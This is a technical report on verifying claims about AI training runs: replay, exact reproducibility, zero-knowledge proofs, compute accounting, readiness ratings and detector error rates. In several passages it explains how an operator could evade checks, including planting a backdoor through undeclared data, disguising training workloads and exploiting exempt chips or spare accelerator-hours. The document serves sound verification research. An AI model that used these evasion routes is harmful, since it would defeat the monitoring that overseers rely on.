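Adding undeclared data is the most worrying of these for a training rule, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of text it doesn't know about. If the developer spreads the extra data through the run, replaying a few random segments should reveal it. At the illustrative facility, a declared run that lasted all year could conceal 10^25 FLOP if about a twentieth of its data were undeclared, and replay would probably catch this. A modest amount of data added to only a few segments could escape detection, and may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

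Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristics. They also point out that a developer might disguise a suspicious jump by using a lower learning rate than it declared, which their tests don't address.

### Why an honest replay differs

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

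Training involves many long sums, and a GPU divides each one among thousands of parallel threads, in a way that differs between types of GPU. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of GPU produced identical models, but runs on different types produced different ones.

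*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed can also produce different random numbers on different hardware.

The result of a replay also depends on the parallel layout, meaning how the work is divided among chips. Changing the number of chips changes the order in which they add up their results. With ordinary data-loading software, it can also change which data goes into each batch. A verifier with 64 chips therefore can't assume that its replay will match a run on 16,384 chips of the same type.

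Proof of learning needs a threshold because of these differences. If the threshold is too low, honest developers fail the test, and setting it too high makes forgery easier. If the results matched exactly, the verifier could compare hashes and wouldn't need a threshold.

### Making replays match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues obtained exact matches by controlling the rounding. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits, which removes most discrepancies between GPUs. Occasionally, two GPUs produce results on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore records the direction of rounding, and the auditor follows that record where their results might round differently.

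The method worked for every pairing of the three GPU types tested, both in training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch and in fine-tuning GPT-2. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step. A dishonest trainer could choose roundings to its advantage, but only to select among models that correct training could have produced. The paper leaves distributed training, in which many machines share a run, for future work.

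Exact matches also make disputes easier to settle. Each side hashes its checkpoints, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole run. If the two final hashes differ, the sides trace the difference back through the earlier hashes to the first checkpoint where they disagree. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

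*Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that imitates the arithmetic of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary CPU. The developer doesn't have to change its training program, and the verifier only needs to know which GPU was used. The software exactly reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in every test. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, but each multiplication of this size takes only about 1.4×10^11 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is about 70 trillion times larger.

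Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, a company that develops verification for machine learning, made training exactly reproducible for a complete language model, OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters. Its software fixes the order of every sum, how very small numbers are handled and the source of random numbers. It also keeps the training data in the same order however many machines take part. Anyone can replay a single step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU and check that every bit matches. No single volunteer could afford to repeat the whole run, so the designers want many volunteers to check different steps.

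*CertiSum* (2026) extends exact matching to chips from different manufacturers and to training with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise than the usual 16-bit arithmetic. Training results were identical on AMD and Nvidia GPUs and across three ways of dividing the work among chips. Training with this method was often still faster than 16-bit training. A verifier using such a method could in principle replay a segment on a much smaller cluster than the developer used, possibly with another manufacturer's chips.

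These results weaken the old objection that numerical noise makes exact replay impossible. In April 2026, Ansari listed proof of learning and related mechanisms among those that lack working prototypes, but OPEN-1B now looks like a prototype for cases where the developer cooperates. OPEN-1B is still far from a frontier run. Everything about the model is public, and its developers designed the run to be reproducible. Exact replay also exposes changes only in the steps someone replays. A check of a thousand random steps would probably miss one poisoned batch in a run of a million steps.

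### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for both replay and a trusted cluster. It lets a prover show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a training step, the prover commits to the old weights, the data and the new weights. It then translates the step into a long list of equations and produces a proof that the committed values satisfy all of them. The verifier checks the proof and learns that the new weights follow from the old ones and the data, but doesn't see any of them.

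But the proof takes a long time to produce. Srivastava and colleagues compared their replay method with zero-knowledge systems published in 2023 and 2024. One, by Garg and colleagues, took 72 seconds for a single training pass of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on about 262,000 items. Another, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, took 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images with a simplified VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The replay method took 6 seconds for the same task.

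Proving all 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take 275 days at the VGG-11 rate of 22 minutes a step, and longer in practice because the GPT-2 steps were far larger. A frontier run of 10^25 FLOP is about 10^15 times larger than the VGG-11 step, which involves very roughly 10^10 FLOP. If proving time grows in proportion, 16,384 copies of the same machine would need about 2.5 million years to prove the run. Newer proof systems may be much faster, but one that was a thousand times faster would still need about 2,500 years.

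For this reason, Shavit rejected zero-knowledge proofs for large-scale training and proposed the trusted cluster instead. Zero-knowledge proofs might be more realistic for a few training steps or a narrow fact about a transcript. Even a proof of the entire run would cover only the run that the developer chose to present.

### True logs and complete logs

A log is true if the training it describes took place as described. Replay, memorisation tests and zero-knowledge proofs help establish this. A true log may be enough to support a history claim, but an absence claim also requires the log to be complete.

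Suppose the operator of the illustrative facility hands over transcripts for 92 percent of the year's accelerator-hours, and every segment replays exactly. The operator attributes the remaining 8 percent to maintenance, crashes and idle time. The hidden run would fit in that 8 percent, so the transcripts don't support the operator's claim, even though they are true.

Replay also doesn't establish how long the original computation took. Suppose the operator declares work that would fill the year if the accelerators ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. If they ran at 42 percent, the work would finish early and leave enough time for the hidden run, yet every declared step would still replay correctly. To rule this out, the verifier needs trustworthy evidence of when each step took place, or a close estimate of how fast the declared program runs on that hardware.

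Scher and Thiergart call the general approach compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries, partly by rerunning some of the declared work. They warn that, with most methods of classifying work, it is difficult to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

In Shavit's scheme, the developer doesn't choose when the chips take snapshots. If the developer leaves a run out of its transcripts, it can't explain the snapshots from that run. A verifier can therefore use the snapshots to check whether the transcripts are complete as well as true, provided the logging firmware stays in place.

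The test still covers only monitored chips. Accelerators also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such work from training. Until there is one, he expects owners will have to exempt some chips from snapshots, and his guarantee doesn't cover those chips. At the illustrative facility, exempting 5 percent of the accelerators would leave 819 unmonitored, slightly more than the 793 the hidden run needs.

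### Reinforcement learning

Most of these methods assume that the developer has a dataset before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the data is created during the run. The model produces many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematical problem, and a program or another model scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model produces the next round. Producing these attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computation.

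The developer therefore can't commit to the data in advance. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend his commitment scheme to this case, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to it. Their first defence works because the developer chooses the data before it knows what the weights will be. In reinforcement learning the developer knows the current weights when each new batch appears, so it could push the model in a chosen direction by selecting or altering the model's attempts. Committing to each batch as it appears would prevent later changes but not this selection.

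Exact reproducibility might offer a way around the problem. The developer could commit to the starting weights, the tasks, the scoring program and the random seed, and the verifier could then regenerate the attempts as well as replay the updates. The regenerated attempts would have to match the originals exactly, since a tiny numerical difference can change one word in an attempt and everything after it. Developers often use separate software for generating attempts and for training, and the two can produce different numerical results. *CertiSum* lists making these results match as one use of its method. If the model searches the web or uses other outside tools, the log would also have to record the tools' responses, and the verifier would need some reason to believe those responses are genuine.

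Reinforcement learning also complicates compute accounting. Suppose 80 percent of the compute in a hidden 10^25 FLOP run goes to generating attempts. The weight updates would then use less than 1 percent of the illustrative facility's annual capacity, and generating the attempts could look like serving customers. A verifier that logs only weight updates could easily miss the run. Snapshots of the chips that generate the attempts might expose it, because their weights would change during training. A chip serving a finished model keeps the same weights until the developer replaces the model.

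## How is the maturity of a mechanism measured?

GPU attestation is a commercial product, exact replay exists for a small public model, and on-chip metering exists only as a design. Engineers use technology readiness levels (TRLs) to compare technologies at such different stages. The levels run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system that has done its job in real use. A NASA researcher devised the first version in 1974, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO audits federal programmes for Congress and has found that many ran late and over budget because managers were too optimistic about how quickly a technology would mature.

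### The nine levels

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* describes what hardware and software must do at each level and what evidence shows that the level has been reached. The right-hand column below applies these definitions to a program that checks training logs by replay.

| TRL | What the level requires | A replay program at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have reported the basic principles | A paper explains why training should repeat from a saved checkpoint |
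| 2 | Someone has formulated a concept or application, still speculative | A protocol exists on paper, perhaps with trials on synthetic data |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the critical function | Separate scripts replay a few steps of a small model |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Logging, hashing and replay run together on a test cluster |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The whole chain runs on systems like those of a real data centre |
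| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment and deals with the critical problems of scale | The prototype checks a full-scale, realistic training run |
| 7 | A prototype works in the actual operational environment | The prototype checks runs in a working data centre |
| 8 | The final system passes its tests | The finished, documented system succeeds in simulated inspections |
| 9 | The final system succeeds in real use | Inspectors have used it to check real claims |

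A project needs documented evidence to reach each of these levels. For levels 4 to 8, this means test results that agree with earlier predictions, and for level 9 it means results from real operation. A design paper with no experiments or modelling behind it reaches level 2 at most.

The middle levels depend on what counts as a "relevant" environment, meaning one that reproduces the conditions that could make the technology fail. On NASA's page, the heading for level 6 requires a demonstration in an "operational" environment, but the hardware description beneath it requires only a "relevant" one. GAO uses "relevant", as does the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, which credits GAO's guide. For training verification, the relevant conditions include a large cluster, routine hardware faults and an operator who is trying to cheat. An assessor who forgets the cheating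 operator could award level 6 to a mechanism that has only been tested with cooperative developers.

### One chip, two levels

A readiness level applies only to a stated function in a stated environment. For cloud customers, GPU attestation is at or near level 9, because it is a finished product that does what they bought it for. That rating would not carry over to a verifier working between rival states, which would use the same feature to find out what thousands of chips did over a year while the party under suspicion had physical possession of them.

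Under GAO's rules, assessors must examine any technology that a system depends on if it is new or used in a new way. That includes technology with a long record of success, if its new environment differs from the one it originally qualified for. By this standard, attestation between rival states drops to about level 3 or 4. Reaching level 5 or 6 would require documented tests in which a well-equipped owner tries to falsify the reports and fails.

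Training logs also have two levels, depending on their purpose. Developers routinely save checkpoints to recover from crashes, and logging for that purpose is at level 9. But a log good enough for recovery may omit the exact batch order or random seed needed for a replay, and a verifier would also want a commitment made at the time of the run.

### Ansari's ratings

Ansari adapted the scale to rate 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. The taxonomy groups the nine levels into four tiers.

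| Tier | TRL | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Physical inspection, export controls, coarse power monitoring |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, software-based location checks, attestation that builds on commercial products |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors, attestation that resists states |
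| Speculative | 1 | No clear route to a working version | Cryptographic control under which several parties must approve a training run |

Attestation appears in two tiers because Ansari separates its commercial form from a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. Ansari gives the lower rating to using trusted execution environments to prove facts about a workload, such as its total compute.

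Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty needs most are also the least mature, especially metering, proof of training and hardware-embedded enforcement. But Ansari also rates physical inspection, power monitoring, chip registries and supply-chain controls as highly suitable for treaties, and each is deployable or near-term in at least one form. The mismatch between need and maturity therefore mainly affects mechanisms that reveal or control what a chip computes.

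Scher and Thiergart draw a similar distinction and suggest that greater access can make up for immature technology. An inspector who is allowed to read all the code running on a cluster doesn't need a new chip to classify the work, although few developers or governments would want to grant that access.

### How reliable are the ratings?

Ansari derived the ratings from published papers and tested none of the mechanisms. Each rating reflects the most advanced state documented in the reviewed literature, and where papers disagreed, Ansari chose the more conservative assessment. Ansari made these judgments alone, without a panel of experts or an independent readiness review. Ansari acknowledges this and adds that secret work by chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further along.

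A rating made this way can be as out of date as the papers behind it. Ansari's low rating for workload attestation rests partly on the claim that confidential computing works on only one GPU at a time, which was already untrue of Nvidia's products. The low rating may still be right for use between states, but the reason would now be tampering, since protecting eight GPUs instead of one doesn't make any of them harder to tamper with.

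By NASA's definitions, Ansari's rating of 2 to 3 for proof of training looks too low when the developer cooperates. Jia and colleagues' replay experiments fit level 3, and OPEN-1B arguably reaches level 4. The rating remains reasonable for a frontier developer with something to hide. The rating for on-chip metering is better supported, because it is based on the absence of any working prototype.

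Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as currently deployable, but notes that no published study gives its false-positive rate. The meters themselves are mature, but NASA's criteria require test results that match predictions, and a detection system without a measured error rate probably could not meet them at level 7.

### Estimates in years

A readiness level doesn't indicate how long it will take to reach the next one. GAO warns that a readiness assessment identifies risks but doesn't measure them or establish whether a programme will meet its schedule. Estimates in years therefore need separate assumptions, and published estimates differ greatly.

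Scher and Thiergart estimate the time to design and implement each mechanism. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

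| Mechanism | Ansari's TRL range | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips by physical inspection | 7–9 | High, under 1 year |
| Registry of training transcripts | No separate rating | High, under 1 year |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | 4–6 with external equipment, 1 on the chip | High, under 1 year |
| Location checks by signal delay | 4–6 in software | High, 2–4 years |
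| Trusted execution environments | 2–3 for checking workloads | Medium, 1–4 years |
| Partial replay | 2–3, as proof of training | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Guarantee processors (FlexHEG) | 2–3 | Medium, 2–5 years |

The other widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues, which Ansari cites. They allow 18 months to 4 years for leading chip firms to develop on-chip mechanisms, then another 4 years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Ansari gives this as "6 to 8+". If development began now, the chips would be widespread enough between spring 2032 and autumn 2034. Ansari worries that this may be too late, because the scheme relies on a few countries controlling the production of advanced chips. That control erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

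The two estimates for guarantee processors agree fairly well on development time and differ mostly on deployment. Scher and Thiergart's quickest option puts a separate processor beside existing AI chips. They estimate that this processor would take one to two years to develop, then about a year to manufacture and fit to chips already in use. For designs that need new AI chips, they say only that replacing enough of the existing stock would take more than a year, which is compatible with Aarne and colleagues' estimate of four years.

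The share of secure chips that counts as "sufficiently widespread" depends on the claim. At the illustrative facility, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 4.8 percent of the year's accelerator-hours, so if there is no other evidence about the old chips, secure chips must make up more than 95.2 percent of the total. An operator that replaced a quarter of its accelerators each year would take about three years and ten months to reach that share. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, 52 percent would be enough, which would take just over two years.

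The estimates for location checks differ because they are based on different adversaries. Brass and Aarne expect a software version to be feasible soon. Scher and Thiergart agree that the protocol is straightforward, but they expect a state to try to extract the chip's secret key. They doubt that current chips could prevent this, and redesigning the chips would add at least two years.

Ansari also applies Aarne and colleagues' timeline to proof of training, where it fits less well. Secure snapshots may need better chips, but replaying a log is mainly a software problem. The trusted cluster on which the two sides run the replay could delay it, since Scher and Thiergart think the cluster might need new hardware.

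Scher and Thiergart published their estimates nearly two years ago. The shorter ones could still be right, because no government has launched the kind of programme the estimates assume. The *Summary* of their paper, which MIRI, their research institute, published in March 2026, gives no new dates. It repeats that inspections could begin almost immediately, but that secure chips still need better protection against tampering.

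One of their estimates also shows how setting a timeline for each mechanism separately can mislead. They estimate less than a year for compute accounting, which adds up a data centre's verified work, but up to five years for replay, which compute accounting partly relies on.

### Scoring the connections

The nine levels rate one technology at a time, so a set of mature components can still make an immature system. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Engineers had evaluated two of its technologies independently, but one used metric units and the other English units. The mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

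Sauser and colleagues therefore add an integration readiness level (IRL) for each connection between two components, also from 1 to 9. *Mastering Systems Integration; Readiness Levels* (Muller, 2025) reproduces the wording of the lower levels. At level 1, engineers have identified an interface. At level 2, they can describe how the components affect each other, and at level 3 the components share a common language. Level 4 adds assurance about the quality of the connection, and level 5 adds enough control to start, manage and end it. The higher levels cover testing and, finally, proven use.

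Sauser's colleagues applied the scale to past failures, including the Mars orbiter and the Ariane 5 rocket, and it highlighted the weak connections. This was a fairly easy test, because they already knew where the failures had occurred.

The system readiness level (SRL) combines both kinds of score. After dividing every TRL and IRL by 9, an assessor calculates a score for each component i:

SRLᵢ = (1/nᵢ) × Σⱼ (IRLᵢⱼ × TRLⱼ)

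The sum covers component i and every component j connected to it, and nᵢ is the number of components in that sum. A component's connection to itself counts as 1. The system's score is the average of its components' scores.

Suppose a verification system consists of attestation at level 9, logging at level 8 and replay at level 7. These are generous, assumed scores for each component in its usual setting. The connections, with scores that are also assumed, are less developed:

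- Attestation to logging is at IRL 2. Engineers know that the chip's report should cover the logging software, but the report and the log have no common format.
- Logging to replay is at IRL 5. The replay program can load a log and rerun a segment on request.
- Attestation to replay is at IRL 1. The replay program needs to know which type of GPU did the work, and engineers have only identified attestation as a possible source.

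The component scores are then:

- Attestation: (1 × 9/9 + 2/9 × 8/9 + 1/9 × 7/9) / 3 = 0.43
- Logging: (2/9 × 9/9 + 1 × 8/9 + 5/9 × 7/9) / 3 = 0.51
- Replay: (1/9 × 9/9 + 5/9 × 8/9 + 1 × 7/9) / 3 = 0.46

Their average is 0.47. With perfect connections, the same three components would score 0.89.

### Can readiness levels be multiplied?

Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objected that several major defence programmes had introduced the score without adequately examining whether it was realistic or mathematically valid. The score's matrix arithmetic makes it look quantitative.

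Readiness levels are ranks. Level 8 is more mature than level 4, but it isn't twice as mature, and the definitions don't make the steps between levels equal. Multiplying ranks can therefore produce an order that depends on the choice of numbers. A component at TRL 8 with a connection at IRL 3 gets a product of 24, while one at TRL 5 with a connection at IRL 5 gets 25 and ranks higher. Suppose the step from TRL 7 to TRL 8 is twice as hard as the others, and an assessor renumbers TRL 8 as 9 to reflect this. The levels are still in the same order, but the first product is now 27, so the first component ranks higher.

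Averaging causes further problems for verification. In the example, raising the rating of the connection between logging and replay from 5 to 9 increases the system's score from 0.47 to 0.55, although there is still no reliable way to tie the log to the chips that supposedly produced it. An assessor can also increase the original score to 0.58 by leaving the connection between attestation and replay out of the diagram.

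Supporters of the score mainly defend its usefulness. In slides on lessons from applying the method, Sauser reports that programmes tend to play down integration and so overestimate their maturity, and that assigning the scores prompts useful team discussions. These are good reasons to score the connections, but they don't justify multiplying the scores. *Monte Carlo Simulation Approach for System Readiness Level Estimation* addresses subjective inputs by replacing fixed scores with simulated ranges. This can show how much the result depends on uncertain judgments, but the method still does arithmetic on ranks.

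A verifier can keep the benefit by reporting the scores separately. In the example, the components are at levels 9, 8 and 7, and the connections are at levels 5, 2 and 1. Anyone deciding what to fund can see from this list that both of attestation's connections need work, which a score of 0.47 would not show.

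## How often would the mechanism be wrong?

A mechanism can be mature and still be wrong too often to be useful. It can miss a violation or raise an alarm about an operator who has followed the rules. A verifier needs to know the rate of each type of error separately.

### Detection, false alarms and accuracy

The detection probability is the chance that the system raises an alarm when a violation of a stated size has occurred. The false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises one when none has. Both need a unit, such as a five-minute observation, a workload or a year at one facility. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent a year means about one false alarm per facility per century. At 1 percent per five-minute observation, the same facility would have more than a thousand false alarms a year.

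Papers on detecting training often report accuracy first, which is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of workloads that break a rule. If 10 of 1,000 workloads do, a program that never raises an alarm is 99 percent accurate even though it misses all 10 violations.

Most detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also produces more false alarms, so a detection probability means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low threshold, and a cloud provider to choose a higher one to avoid flagging its own customers.

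### Where the 95 percent comes from

Ansari reports that classifiers have reached 95 percent accuracy "in identifying AI training" and rates the method as deployable where operators cooperate. The figure comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which words it slightly differently, as 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. That paper cites *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) for it.

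Weiss and colleagues worked on a different problem. They wanted to use readings such as the GPU's temperature, memory use and power draw to identify which neural network a job was training. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which came from 3,430 hand-labelled jobs run on a university cluster of Nvidia V100 GPUs. The labels cover ten types of network, subdivided into 26 versions, and only about a tenth of the jobs trained language models. The aim was to help data centres match hardware to users' needs.

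All of those jobs were AI training, with no inference or scientific computing, so the data can't be used to measure how well a classifier separates training from other work. The 95 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that a verifier would detect 95 percent of training jobs or wrongly flag only 5 percent of other jobs.

The figure may also be too optimistic for the original question. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues split the 19,481 GPU recordings into training and test sets with a standard routine that balances the classes but doesn't keep a job's recordings together, so recordings from one job could end up in both sets. Their best methods also summarised the whole recording, so they can only be applied after the job finishes.

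None of the jobs was disguised. Heim and colleagues warned that customers might hide their workloads, and that the standardised software and small range of hardware in such studies may not represent a working data centre. They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when false positives are reported to a regulator. Later sources repeated the number without these warnings, although Ansari did note the lack of tests against evasion.

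### Detectors built for the purpose

Three studies from 2026 directly address how often a verifier would be wrong. In one, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine built-in GPU readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. Their method was 98.2 percent accurate, with a detection probability of 98.9 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent.

They then spent five rounds disguising training workloads and retraining the detector. In the second round, a detector trained only on honest workloads caught between 0 and 91 percent of the disguised ones, depending on the method. Retraining on other disguises helped a great deal. By the last round, the attacker could study the detector's internals, and a retrained detector caught 43 to 87 percent of training under disguises it hadn't been trained on. Detection rose to at least 99.6 percent when the disguised training ran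 on several GPUs, and frontier runs use thousands. But the largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, and the results assume that the operator can't falsify the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five seconds of data, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of four disguises that were new to it. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth, which mixes small updates to a few added weights into ordinary inference. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during a weight update raised detection of this disguise to at least 98 percent.

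Kimpson and colleagues, whose simulated power meter was described earlier, fix the false-alarm rate first and then measure detection, which is the order a verifier would want. Together, the three studies begin to fill the gaps that Ansari noted in April 2026. A measured error rate from a full-size data centre is still missing.

### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose a detector recognises 95 percent of violations and clears 95 percent of honest workloads. A verifier applies it to 1,000 workloads, of which 10 are violations. The expected results are:

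| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Honest workloads | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms are real, or about 16 percent. The detector is no worse than advertised. Honest workloads outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so a small share of them produces most of the alarms. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. For a base rate b, a detection probability d and a false-alarm rate a, the share of alarms that are real is

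bd / (bd + (1 − b)a).

With Rahman and Tajdari's rates, about 25 percent of the alarms in this example would be real. The share was higher in their own test, at 97.4 percent, because most of their runs were training runs.

Improving the detection probability barely helps. Even if the mechanism caught every violation, only 17 percent of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raises that share to 49 percent, and cutting it to 0.1 percent raises it to 91 percent. If an agreement works, though, violations will be much rarer than 1 in 100. At 1 in 100,000, fewer than 1 percent of alarms would be real even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

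The number of false alarms also depends on the volume of checks. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on a system for rival states, Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce at least a thousand false alarms a day.

An alarm can still justify a closer look, since in the example it raises the chance of a violation from 1 percent to 16 percent. Suppose the verifier applies a second test with the same error rates to the 59 flagged workloads. If the two tests make errors for unrelated reasons, about 78 percent of the workloads flagged by both will be real violations. The second test adds no information if the same innocent feature triggers both.

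### How many samples does a verifier need?

Replaying or inspecting everything would take too many resources, so most schemes rely on random samples. Suppose that for each sample, the verifier checks what one randomly chosen accelerator was doing at one random moment. Let f be the share of accelerator-hours that the operator misused, and s the chance that the verifier recognises misuse in a sample that contains it.

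A single sample falls on misuse and exposes it with probability f × s, so it fails to expose the violation with probability 1 − fs. If the samples are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − fs)^n. The detection probability is therefore

1 − (1 − fs)^n.

At the illustrative facility, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP uses 4.84 percent of the year's accelerator-hours. The table gives the number of samples needed for a 95 percent chance of detection.

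| Size of the hidden run | Share of the year, f | Samples if s = 1 | Samples if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.48% | 618 | 1,237 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.8% | 61 | 123 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 48% | 5 | 11 |

Sixty-one checks is a small number for a facility with 143.5 million accelerator-hours in a year, because the number needed depends only on the share of those hours that is misused. A facility ten times as large would need about 618 checks to detect the same 10^25 FLOP run, because the run would use one-tenth as large a share of its hours.

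Each of the same 61 samples could also wrongly flag an honest operator. If the false-alarm rate is 1 percent per sample, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.99^61, or 46 percent. With 123 samples, it is 71 percent. Keeping the yearly chance at 5 percent with 61 samples would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.08 percent per sample.

Another solution, which takes fewer resources, is to count mismatches. Suppose the verifier takes 132 samples and raises an alarm only if four or more fail. If 1 percent of honest samples fail and s = 1, the verifier would still detect the hidden run 95 percent of the time, and an honest operator would face an alarm in only 4.4 percent of years. But the verifier has to know how often honest samples fail. If the rate is 3 percent instead of 1 percent, the same rule would raise an alarm against an honest operator in 56 percent of years.

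### When samples aren't independent

These calculations assume that the list of accelerators is complete, that every accelerator-hour has the same chance of selection, and that the operator can't predict or influence the choice.

They also assume that the check fails at random. If s is 0.5, each check might have an even chance of recognising any kind of misuse, in which case 123 samples are enough. But the check might instead always recognise half of the possible disguises and never the rest. An operator using a disguise the check never recognises would then escape detection however many samples the verifier took.

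Kimpson and colleagues found something close to this. They divided a simulated day into 288 five-minute windows, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Raising an alarm at the first suspicious window would flag most honest facilities within a day, so they combined the windows. They compared each window's score with those of 5,000 innocent windows to calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. They then converted p into a factor, 1/(2√p), and multiplied the factors together as the day went on, raising an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window in the top quarter of innocent scores raises the product, and any other window lowers it. Two windows that score higher than all 5,000 innocent ones could trigger the alarm on their own.

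In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15 percent. But it can also miss runs repeatedly. A run keeps the same rhythm all day, so one that is hard to detect in one window tends to be hard to detect in the next. Under the most effective disguise, the evidence against 25 of 200 runs didn't grow on average, and the method would not flag them however long the verifier watched.

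What an inspector samples can matter as much as how many samples they take. Suppose an inspector selects whole chips and reads every snapshot saved on them, and each chip saves one every ten days on average, as Shavit assumed. If the hidden run used every accelerator for 18 days, each chip has about an 83 percent chance of holding an incriminating snapshot, and inspecting two chips would detect the run with 97 percent probability. If the run used 793 accelerators all year, the inspector needs 61 chips. A cheating operator who expected chip inspections would therefore use fewer accelerators for longer.

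### How many trials support a low error rate?

A mechanism can raise no false alarms in a test and still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a false alarm is (1 − p)^n. That chance is about 5 percent when p is 3/n, so n clean trials support a rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a rate under 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean trials. The illustrative facility needs a rate of 0.08 percent for its 61 samples, which would take about 3,600.

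Published tests are too small to establish very low error rates. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold of their extra rule so that it mislabelled none of their 420 recordings of inference or non-AI work. Even if those recordings had played no part in setting the threshold, zero errors would support only a false-alarm rate below about 0.7 percent. Likewise, a detector that catches all 200 training runs in a test could still miss 1.5 percent of training runs in general.

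The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Rahman and Tajdari classified 26,496 windows, but these came from 1,396 runs, and neighbouring windows overlap. They correctly kept each run's windows together when they split the data. For estimating the false-alarm rate, the number of different honest workloads matters more than the number of windows, because even 3,000 windows from one quiet afternoon would be weak evidence about the rest of the year.

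### Innocent causes

Large clusters break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori et al., 2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, the same number of accelerators as in the illustrative facility. Over 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At that rate the illustrative facility would have about 2,800 interruptions a year.

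Each interruption can leave a gap in a log or stop a chip from answering a challenge. If the verifier sends one random attestation challenge a day and each accelerator is out of service 1 percent of the time, an honest operator would fail three or four challenges a year. The verifier would need some other way to confirm that the chips that did not answer were out of service.

Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because a faulty chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, and the training run continues. Meta attributed six of its interruptions to this cause, a rate of about 40 a year. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected such faults to affect training every week or two.

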